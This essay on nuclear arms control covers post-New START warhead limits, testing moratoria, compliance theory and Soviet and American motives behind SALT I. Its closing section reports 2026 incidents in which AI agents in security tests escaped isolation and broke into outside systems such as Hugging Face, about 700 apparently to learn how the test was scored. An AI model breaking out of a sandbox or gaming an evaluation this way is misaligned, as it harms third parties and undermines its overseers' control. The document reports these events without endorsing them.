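### Warhead limits and nuclear testing in late 2026

No treaty now limits how many long-range warheads the United States and Russia may deploy. Moscow had proposed keeping the New START limits after the treaty expired, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday".

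There is no clear sign yet of a rapid build-up by either country. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia deploys 1,796 long-range warheads and the United States 1,670. Both figures are above New START's limit of 1,550, but they include all the weapons kept at bomber bases, which the treaty did not count. They also date largely from around the time New START expired, so they are little evidence of what has happened since. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 9,745 usable warheads worldwide in January 2026, about 130 more than a year before, though part of the increase comes from a revised estimate of Russian forces.

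China is the main reason a simple return to the old limits would be difficult. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more silos and mobile launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. But it has about 620 warheads, roughly a seventh of Russia's usable stockpile, so counting only launchers would overstate the relative size of its arsenal.

The halt in testing has held up better than the missile treaties. The last confirmed nuclear test was North Korea's in September 2017. But in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which they deny, and ordered American tests "on an equal basis". *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found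 it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's instruction to prepare nuclear tests a direct threat to the moratorium (quoted in RT's *Захарова*, 2026).

American officials say that China carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020. Daryl Kimball explained in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the available seismic data are inconclusive and that nobody can demand an inspection, because the CTBT cannot enter into force until nine more countries ratify it. Kimball recommends voluntary checks at the old test sites in the meantime. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

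On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has consistently rejected three-way negotiations on reductions. Their declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war repeats a line that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The INF Treaty followed two years later, but American and Soviet delegations were already negotiating over missiles in Geneva in 1985.

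## The view that states sign only what suits their rivalry

The first theorists of arms control argued that it doesn't depend on goodwill. In 1961 Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, who later criticised American opposition to a full test ban, wrote that two rivals can want some of the same things, such as avoiding an accidental war and spending less on preparing for one. In their view, a government signs a treaty for much the same reason that it buys a submarine, because it expects to be safer. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sums up their idea as an "enlargement" of military strategy.

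Sceptics accept that governments sign only what helps them in their rivalry, and conclude that they will leave out the weapons they think they need to win it, so the treaty will reflect the competition instead of restraining it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile governments will not limit weapons they regard as critical to their political goals. It cites the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book *House of Cards* is subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*.

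### Why good compliance can mean little

By the early 1990s many scholars had noticed that governments mostly keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. They concluded that most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that discussion solves these problems better than punishment does. The Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials sorted out complaints in private, worked much as these scholars recommended.

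Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that existing treaties are mostly easy to keep, because governments choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect somebody to break. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether orchestra rehearsals matter. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by three quarters, and in another that has not. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music.

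An agreement's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the reward for cheating grows faster than the reward for complying.

Suppose two countries sign a shallow treaty that is worth 2 points a year to each while both comply. A country that cheats gets 3 points that year, 1 more than it would get by complying. If its rival then abandons the treaty for a year, the cheater loses 2 points and ends up worse off. Now suppose they sign a deeper treaty worth 6 points a year to each, and a country that cheats while its rival disarms gets 33 that year. Cheating earns 27 extra points, so the rival has to abandon the treaty for five years to leave the cheater worse off. The rival would also lose 6 points in each of those years, so it may not carry out a threat to do so.

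Downs and colleagues give a similar example with tariffs. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them by the same amount. A cut of 5 per cent will last if each country knows that cheating would bring back high tariffs for two periods. The strongest threat, a permanent return to high tariffs, can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 per cent.

They find the same pattern in arms control. SALT II would have let the number of MIRVed land-based missiles grow by 40 per cent between its signing and 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited large warships, was much more ambitious, and its members broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers came out at about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers were 20 per cent over their announced size. (Downs and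 colleagues also count the *Yamato*, a gigantic Japanese battleship, but Japan began building it after leaving the treaty.)

The INF Treaty and START I are harder for them to explain, because both required large cuts but had no formal means of punishing violations. They reply that these treaties may have altered behaviour less than they appear to, because the Soviet Union had changed so much by the time it signed them that its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without them. They add that nobody would measure NATO's influence by comparing Germany's conduct during the Second World War with its conduct afterwards.

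All this is a good reason not to treat compliance as evidence of constraint. But depth is hard to measure, and the result depends on the baseline. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation at signing or the trend before it. They call the Interim Agreement shallow because it froze land-based launchers at the existing number. But the agreement looks deep for the Soviet Union if we use the trend instead, because the country would have added another 1,000 land-based missiles in five years at its earlier pace.

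### Why rivals refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think countries refuse to let rivals inspect them freely because the inspectors would also learn things that would help the rival in a war. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could in principle avoid the cost of an arms race by negotiating the outcome it would lead to. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a country could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

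Their model has two states, A and B. B could build a new weapon, and A wants to stop it. In each period:

1. A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to try to build the weapon. The attempt costs money and may fail.
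4. A may detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if B is open to monitoring. If the attempt succeeds, both sides know it, and B can demand a larger share from then on.

Without an arms control deal, B tries to build the weapon, and A either accepts this or acts against it. In a deal, B agrees not to arm, and A gives it a larger share in return. Both can be better off because B doesn't spend money on the weapon and they avoid any conflict over it.

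The simplest case is a "closed deal", in which A relies on its own satellites and spies. Such a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. S is the total the two sides save by having a deal. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than after A caught and punished it. An attempt to build the weapon costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. δ is slightly below 1 because states care a little less about the future than the present.

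Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 0.1, S is 2 and G is 5. The right side is then 0.8 and the left side is 0.36 + 1.44τ, so the deal works if A has at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapon is worth more to B, so that G is 6, A needs a 43 per cent chance. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when the other side has none.

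If A's satellites and spies cannot detect cheating well enough, B can admit inspectors. But inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. If they learn too much, A may do better by breaking the deal and attacking. Suppose A needs at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but any inspection that gives it more than 50 per cent would also expose B's defences. No amount of inspection then satisfies both sides, so they make no deal.

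In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however much B wanted the weapon. The obstacle is the other information that inspections reveal.

These results depend on several simplifications. Each state acts as a single decision-maker. Both know all the costs and probabilities, and the only secret is whether B is trying to arm. Monitoring can miss an attempt but never raises a false alarm, and it costs nothing to run. B arms fully or not at all. In the main version only B can arm, though Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can.

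### Warships, palaces and satellites

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit any, partly because they would have seen how few military supplies it had, a shortage the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing their promise to defend it against Germany.

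By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

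American and Soviet officials recognised the same problem during the Cold War. A CIA report of 1951 warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also reveal more American secrets. The same worry was one reason the United States later dropped its demand for almost unlimited inspections in the INF talks. For a Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, the INF negotiators agreed that American inspectors would use a sensor at the gate, which showed whether a missile was banned without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

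The LTBT also fits the model well. Kennedy told the Senate that it prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police", which makes it a closed deal. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness, the sort of worry that rules out an open deal.

SALT I is a less certain case. Coe and Vaynman compare it with a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze the number of missiles and bombers. They think SALT I succeeded because satellites had improved enough by then to replace inspectors. But American satellites were already photographing Soviet missile sites in the early 1960s, and a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers, which seems to explain its agreement to SALT I at least as well as better satellites do.

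The model does not explain MIRVs well. A ban on flight tests looked feasible as a closed deal before the first American test, but the American government wanted the weapon. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state that wants superiority should still prefer to get it at less expense through negotiation. This assumes that the two sides can agree on what a state would receive for giving up a weapon, and the White House in 1969 was not looking for such an agreement.

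Verification is also more political than the model implies. In the talks on a full test ban, each government proposed a number of inspections based on how much uncertainty it would accept. Daley points out that seismology did not determine these numbers. Opponents of a ban could always ask for more certainty.

The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the problem is important. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, which makes it hard to say how often fear of inspection, rather than something else, prevents a deal.

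### What American leaders wanted from the treaties

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three reasons for limiting weapons. Some people want disarmament, meaning fewer weapons and weaker military interests. Others want stability, which means limiting weapons that tempt a country to strike first. A third group wants advantage and seeks limits that restrain its rival more than its own side. Officials in the same government often supported the same treaty for different reasons.

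Kennedy appealed to more than one of these groups when he sent the test ban to the Senate. In *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) promised that the treaty "does not halt American nuclear progress" and said the United States would use its lead in underground testing. He warned that if testing stayed unrestricted, other powers could develop weapons more cheaply and quickly by testing in the open air than underground. He also said that the tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance. If that was true, the United States was giving up little of military value.

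Kennedy needed the Senate's approval, so he had reason to stress American strength. In the same message, he said the treaty would "radically limit the testing in which both nations would otherwise engage" and called it a first step toward limiting the arms race. The message therefore can't show that advantage was his main purpose, though it shows he thought the Senate would be hard to persuade without appealing to it.

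Nixon's private remarks are better evidence. In August 1971 he told the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". Less than three weeks before he signed SALT I, he told Kissinger he "couldn't care less about it". The historian Francis Gavin, quoted by Kieninger, explains that Nixon negotiated anyway because the Vietnam War had left Americans with no appetite for a bigger arms race. Nixon would have liked to recover the nuclear superiority of the early 1960s but couldn't get the money for it. According to the National Security Archive, he and Kissinger also hoped to link the talks to Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East.

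Kissinger's motives were mixed. In a May 1969 memorandum, he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". At a briefing in June 1972, he assured senators that SALT I had confined the competition to technology, where the United States led. But he also told them that extra nuclear power no longer brought a matching increase in political strength, and that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to seek a decisive advantage. He may have believed both things, or wanted the votes of senators who disagreed with each other.

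The strongest evidence that officials used arms control to compete is Maurer's account of how the Pentagon changed its position on missile defence. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers, electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted any agreement to allow all 12 Safeguard sites. In the autumn of 1969 they realised that Congress would not pay for them, and began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to whatever level of defence Congress would fund for the United States. The United States proposed very low limits in April 1970, and the Soviet delegation accepted the principle at once.

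That summer it began to seem that Congress might pay for four sites after all, and the Pentagon then insisted on four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators spent most of a year on this and retreated to two for one, while the Soviet delegation held out for equal numbers. Laird and Packard next proposed putting several short-range interceptors beside each American missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union would keep only its site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they knew the Soviets would never agree.

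The final treaty set equal limits for both countries, but Laird and Packard got some of what they wanted. The United States could run a site, test components and research more advanced defences. It could also withdraw if it decided its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause that the Soviet delegation and the American supporters of stability thought unnecessary. Laird and Packard saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until Congress was ready to pay for a large defence. Gerard Smith and the Secretary of State, William Rogers, wanted to keep missile defences small permanently. Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* argues that a central purpose of SALT for American leaders was to steer the race towards American strengths. The ABM records support this for the Pentagon, but they also show that other senior officials wanted real restraint.

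### What is known of Soviet motives

Two rivals can each expect the same treaty to give them an advantage over the other, though at most one can be right. In 1922 the United States got a larger battleship fleet than Japan, and Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. Two governments may also disagree about which weapons will matter in ten years. In 1972 Kissinger was counting on American technology, while the Soviet Union had secured more launchers and had larger missiles to put in them. Soviet planners may have thought they had the better deal.

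Historians can't say this with much confidence, because they have seen few internal Soviet records. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives "limited and mixed", though he sees some reason to think that the leadership still wanted a margin of superiority. Asman's *The Limits of Arm Control* (1983), written for the Heritage Foundation, went much further, claiming that the Soviet Union rejected nuclear equality as a goal and used the talks to obstruct American programmes. His evidence is mostly the number of new weapons the Soviet Union built after 1972. But the United States also added thousands of warheads in those years, which Asman would not have accepted as proof that it rejected equality.

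The Soviet position on missile defence is easier to interpret. The Soviet Union quickly accepted low limits and then refused to let the Americans have more sites. A government that feared American technology would have done this, but so would one that had come to agree with Smith about stability.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which both feared could lead to a war between them. The test ban fits this explanation, since Kennedy hoped it would restrain China, and the Soviet Union was openly quarreling with China when it signed. Rivals can therefore have a reason to cooperate on a treaty even when they act entirely out of self-interest.

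Memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings help explain why the Soviet Union objected to inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Gorbachev's government concluded that the generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly affect the military balance. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new judgement that inspections were fairly safe. The government's conclusion is also a problem for their model, which treats each state as a single actor. If the generals had been protecting themselves all along, the Soviet Union may have rejected some earlier agreements that it could safely have accepted.

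### Whether self-interested agreements change behaviour

Statistics can help separate a treaty's effect from the reasons for joining it, but they require data on many countries, not just two superpowers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly 200 members, and they seldom try to build nuclear weapons. That could be because most of them never wanted any. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to join this one, and compared members with non-members that had similar inclinations. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

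This is evidence against the claim that treaties only record what states had already decided. It is not conclusive, because a government that has privately given up on the bomb may sign for that reason, and its record on other treaties would not reveal that decision. The result is also hard to apply to SALT, because most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up, while the United States and the Soviet Union were limiting weapons they already relied on.

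Defenders of arms control reply more generally that an agreement signed for selfish reasons can still have an effect. Each country may prefer neither building a weapon to both building it, yet still build it if there is no agreement. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, thinks American and Soviet agreements arguably kept the arms race from getting worse while benefiting both sides. In Coe and Vaynman's model, countries act only in their own interest, yet a deal stops one of them from building a weapon it would otherwise have tried to build. Their best historical example is the naval treaties, which held back spending on large warships for more than a decade. The treaties had little effect on the rest of the arms race, and competition in aircraft and armies continued.

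A treaty can also outlast the reasons for signing it. Laird and Packard had hoped for a pause in missile defence until Congress changed its mind. The pause lasted 30 years, and in the 1980s Congress used the treaty to stop Reagan from testing the kind of advanced defences that Laird and Packard had wanted to keep possible. But the two had also fought to keep the right to withdraw, and the United States eventually used it.

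## What would have been built without the treaties

All four views depend on a guess about what the two countries would have built if they had signed nothing. The launcher freeze in the Interim Agreement is the best place to test such guesses, because historians can compare its limits with the pace of building before 1972, each government's plans, and American intelligence forecasts of Soviet forces. These baselines lead to very different estimates of what would have been built without the freeze.

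### The pace of building before 1972

The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based missiles in 1967, so if that trend had continued, it would have added none during the five years of the freeze.

The Soviet trend depends on which years you compare. American agencies counted about 900 Soviet launchers in 1968, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. For 1970, the Soviet records in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* list 1,254 launchers for newer missiles, and the Soviet Union also had about 209 for older ones. The total therefore rose by around 280 a year. But over the next two years, the number of launchers for newer missiles rose by only 39.

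| Soviet pace, continued for five years | Extra land-based launchers |
|---|---|
| 1968–70 | about 1,400 |
| Average usually given for the SALT I talks, 200 a year | 1,000 |
| 1970–72 | about 100 |

The sharp slowdown in Soviet building came well before the freeze was signed, even though it looks like the best evidence that the freeze worked. In October 1972 the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* reported that the large deployment programmes of the 1960s "have now run their course". The Soviet Union had stopped deploying its largest missile, the SS-9, in 1970, and the missile force's share of military spending had been falling. The country had 1,527 launchers in service and another 91 under construction. The freeze let it finish all 91, which gave the official total of 1,618.

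The CIA assumed that a silo took two years to build, so the Soviets probably started most of those 91 silos during the talks, which opened in November 1969. This weakens the argument, which defenders of the agreement could make, that the Soviets may have slowed down because they expected a treaty.

The rate at which Soviet factories built missiles during the talks shows how fast the Soviet Union could have expanded its force, but not that it meant to. Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, puts the rate at 200 to 300 new missiles a year. If each had needed a new silo, the freeze would have blocked a large expansion, but most replaced old missiles. On Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union put about 1,000 missiles of newer types into its silos between 1972 and 1978, while the number of launchers for all but the oldest missiles rose by only 123.

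### What the two governments had planned

Kissinger later wrote in *Time* that the agreed totals "reflected exactly" the American force that the Pentagon had chosen "long before there was any thought of arms control". He was defending an agreement he had negotiated, but the Pentagon's plans support his claim. It was replacing missiles and planning a new submarine, and neither required more launchers before 1977.

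Soviet plans are harder to establish. Podvig studied them using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The key decisions came out of a dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s that participants called the "small civil war". One side wanted to keep the existing missiles, which stood in weak silos and would be useful mainly if the Soviet Union fired first. The other side wanted missiles that could survive an attack and strike back. It won, and the Soviet Union decided to put MIRVs in stronger silos.

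The planners wanted 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s, and no increase after that. The Soviet Union did almost exactly this. According to Podvig's tables, in 1985 it had 278 SS-18s with ten warheads each, 360 SS-19s with six and 140 SS-17s with four, or 5,500 warheads. Its other land-based missiles carried about 950 more, for a total of about 6,450. The same calculation for 1988 gives about 6,500.

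Podvig concludes that internal factors limited the programme, "not necessarily" arms control. The government approved three different MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus, and the cost of converting silos seems to have determined how many missiles it deployed.

This is the best evidence that the Soviet Union would have built much the same force anyway, but it has two weaknesses. The planners were working while the SALT delegations were meeting, so they may have expected a limit on silos and chosen to put more warheads into existing ones for that reason. The target was also a number of warheads, which SALT I did not restrict, so it doesn't show how many launchers the Soviets would have wanted without a freeze.

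The Soviet Union had at least one plan for more launchers. In the mid-1970s it intended to deploy about 260 road-mobile Temp-2S missiles by 1985, but it gave them up in the SALT II negotiations. It may not have sacrificed much, because it was dissatisfied with the missile and soon began developing a better one.

### How well American intelligence predicted Soviet forces

Each year the American intelligence agencies agreed on a forecast of Soviet long-range forces. These forecasts would be the most useful baseline if they had been reliable.

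| Forecast made in | What the agencies expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | "some hundreds" of land-based launchers by the end of the decade | about 1,460 in 1970 |
| 1968 | more land-based launchers than the United States by 1970 | correct |
| 1972 | about 2,100 to 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles by mid-1977 | about 3,150 in 1977 |
| 1974 | 7,000 to 14,000 such warheads by the mid-1980s | about 6,450 in 1985 |
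| 1981–82 | about 10,000 such warheads by 1988 | about 6,500 |

(The results for warheads come from Podvig's missile counts. The figure for 1977 treats a cluster aimed at one target as a single warhead, as the 1972 forecast did, while the later ones count every warhead.)

In 1964 the agencies did not believe the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers. The CIA explained at the time that they thought the Soviet Union knew the United States would detect any such attempt and outbuild it. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says the forecasters failed to see how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up. By the mid-1960s officials in Washington had begun to distrust the estimates, and those of 1966 and 1967 disagreed significantly about how many missiles to expect, according to the Wilson Center.

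The forecasts of launcher numbers became accurate in the 1970s because analysts assumed from 1971 that the Soviets would keep to the SALT ceilings, according to a 1989 review reprinted in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. All five scenarios in the 1972 forecast included this assumption. The forecasts therefore can't show what the Soviet Union would have built without the ceilings.

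The 1972 forecast briefly considered what might happen if the freeze lapsed in 1977. The analysts thought the Soviet Union might add up to 120 large missiles, 400 small ones and 300 mobile ones by the middle of 1980. That is 820 launchers in three years, or about 270 a year, close to the pace of the late 1960s. But this was an estimate of what Soviet industry could do at its fastest. To reach it, the Soviets would have had to stop refitting their existing silos or work faster than they ever had.

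Nothing like this happened after the agreement expired in October 1977. The number of newer land-based launchers stayed at 1,416 until 1979 and then fell slightly. This is a poor test of what would have been built without the treaties, because both governments had said they would keep respecting the limits while they negotiated SALT II.

The freeze still allowed the Soviet Union to put new missiles into old silos, so the pace of that work is a better test. American analysts expected it to match the pace of the late 1960s. In 1975 they predicted that the Soviet Union would replace over 90 per cent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 per cent. The CIA's review found the same overestimate in every forecast from 1974 to 1986, and noted that the Soviets never again came close to their earlier pace. Since they did not return to that pace in work the freeze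 allowed, they probably would not have dug new silos that fast without the freeze.

The forecasts also show how much a treaty's estimated effect depends on the baseline. The agencies forecast 10,000 warheads for 1988 on the assumption that the Soviet Union would ignore SALT II, and the actual number was about 6,500. SALT II therefore prevented about 3,500 warheads if the forecast is the right baseline, but none if the Soviet plan is.

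All the baselines also treat each country's programme as fixed, although each government was watching the other. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* criticises American analysts for rarely considering that Soviet plans might depend on what the United States did. The agencies had argued about this in 1972, when the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency complained that the forecast exaggerated American influence. He believed that the Soviets would press on with new weapons whatever the United States did. If he was wrong, a world without the freeze might have had more missiles than either government planned in 1972. American officials would have been less sure how many Soviet missiles to expect, and might have asked for more of their own.

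### Where the limits probably did matter

The limits on submarines seem to have been tighter than the limit on silos, since Soviet shipyards were evidently building right up to them. In October 1972 the Soviet Union had 44 modern missile submarines in service or under construction, and the CIA expected it to build about seven more a year. At that rate it would reach its limit of 62 in less than three years. By 1978, according to the Heritage Foundation, American intelligence had counted 64. The Carter administration replied that the extra boats did not yet count toward the limit because they had not begun sea trials.

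The exchange rule also required the Soviet Union to dismantle an old launcher for each submarine launcher beyond 740. By 1976 it had to dismantle 51 old launchers, and it was late in dismantling 41 of them.

Most of these old launchers had little military value. The Soviet Union had 209 launchers for its oldest intercontinental missiles, the SS-7 and SS-8, and 134 of them were at unprotected sites that a nearby explosion would have destroyed. In October 1972 the CIA saw signs that the Soviets had already begun to close some of these sites, although they had only 516 submarine launchers in service and did not yet have to dismantle anything. The other 75 were better protected, and the CIA thought the missile force might want to keep them. So the exchange rule probably led the Soviets to retire some missiles sooner, and may have forced them to retire a few dozen that they would otherwise have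 kept.

Podvig's tables contain another sign that the Soviets took the ceilings seriously. They list 1,398 land-based missiles in every year from 1980 to 1990 except 1985, when there were 1,397. During that time the Soviet Union introduced 288 mobile Topol missiles and two other new types. The total barely changed even as these missiles were added, which suggests that officials were counting against a limit.

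The treatment of some of the oldest silos supports the same conclusion. From 1980 to 1984, about 100 of them held missiles without warheads. They disappear from the yearly table in 1985, when the first 99 Topols appear. The Soviets seem to have kept useless launchers to exchange for new ones later. But if they had been desperate for more silos, they would not have left 100 without warheads for five years.

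The CIA's 1989 review also says that the Soviets slowed some weapons programmes to stay within arms control limits. It gives this as one of three reasons why new weapons appeared later than expected. The other two were technical problems and American misunderstanding of what the Soviet military wanted.

Podvig names only one clear success for arms control, SALT II's limit on the number of warheads on each type of missile. Before the treaty, Soviet designers had considered an SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads and an SS-19 with 18. But he suspects that they may have dropped the idea because such missiles were impractical.

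### Whether the freeze held America back more

American hawks thought the freeze constrained the United States rather than the Soviet Union, because it stopped the United States from matching the Soviet lead in launchers while the Soviet Union went on improving its forces. A 1976 CIA review reached a similar conclusion, that Soviet leaders had apparently treated arms control mainly as a way of "constraining US force development".

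The first half of this claim is weak, because the United States was not trying to build more launchers. In the autumn of 1972, officials discussed an equal ceiling for SALT II at the Soviet level of about 2,500 missiles and bombers, which would have let the United States add 300. Kissinger was unsure whether Congress would pay for them, according to the Pentagon history *SALT II*. The Vladivostok ceiling of 1974 allowed the United States to expand its force, but it still had 1,710 missile launchers at the end of the decade. Congress and the Pentagon's preferences held the number down more than the freeze did.

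The second half is partly right, because the Soviet Union continued a large programme that the freeze barely touched. But the hawks thought this programme would soon allow it to destroy nearly all the American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. They called the coming years the "window of vulnerability". In 1978 American intelligence projected that no more than about 17 of 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive such an attack in 1988.

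That projection depended on how accurate Soviet missiles were. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of a circle around the target in which half the warheads land. They put this radius at 220 to 280 metres for the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s. The test results in Kataev's papers show a radius of about 400 metres.

The difference is larger than it sounds. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres. With a radius of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 per cent chance of success and two have an 86 per cent chance. With a radius of 400 metres, the chances fall to 32 and 54 per cent. (This assumes that every missile works, which real planners could not.)

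Podvig used the Soviet figures to recalculate the threat and found that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. He also found that most of the Soviet effort went into surviving an attack. Designers strengthened silos, protected electronics against radiation and worked on mobile missiles. In 1980 the government shelved a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. Even so, about 40 per cent of Soviet silos were weak in 1979, and Podvig estimates that only about 300 land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike.

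Podvig's figures come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres. A real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000, though a longer flight would normally make a missile less accurate. Most of the evidence also comes from one official's papers, but it would have to be badly wrong for the window of vulnerability to have existed. The freeze did not give the Soviet Union a usable advantage, and there is little sign that it stopped the United States from building any missiles it wanted.

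### Records that would narrow the dispute

The biggest gap is in Soviet records from before 1972. Kataev took up his post in 1974, after the main decisions. Podvig's account of the "small civil war" rests on interviews with two former officials and two later books, one of which he edited. The most useful document would be a schedule of silo construction from 1969 or 1970 that ran past 1972. If it listed hundreds of new silos that the Soviet Union later cancelled, the freeze mattered a great deal. If it ended with the 91 silos already under way, the freeze recorded a decision the Soviets had already made.

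The order to stop deploying the SS-9 in 1970 would also help, especially if it gave a reason. So would the Soviet Council of Ministers' directive to comply with the SALT agreements, which the CIA knew of in 1972. The directive's instructions to individual ministries might show which projects they had to change. Naval plans from the same period could show whether the Soviet Union had wanted more than 62 submarines.

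Interviewers working for the Pentagon filled some of the gaps in the early 1990s by questioning senior Soviet officers and planners. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet commanders saw from satellite photographs that American silos were close together and poorly protected, and concluded that the missiles in them were meant for a first strike. This suggests that Soviet planners did react to American forces, as some of the CIA's critics thought. But the officials were recalling motives from 20 years earlier, and such memories are less reliable evidence than a construction schedule.

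On the American side, we lack evidence of what the Pentagon would have requested if the talks had failed. Its existing plans show only what it wanted while it thought an agreement was possible. If draft budgets from 1970 and 1971 turned out to include more Minuteman silos, that would weaken Kissinger's claim that the freeze matched what the Pentagon had already chosen.

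## What governments agreed after the AI incidents of 2026

The first international agreements to follow an AI scare are only weeks old, and the evidence about them consists mostly of press statements, whereas historians have had fifty years to search the archives on SALT I. Still, these agreements are the first real test of whether governments respond to an AI shock as they did to the Cuban missile crisis.

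### Break-ins and calls for a slowdown

In July 2026 the American company OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

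Anthropic, a rival company, then disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, which CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

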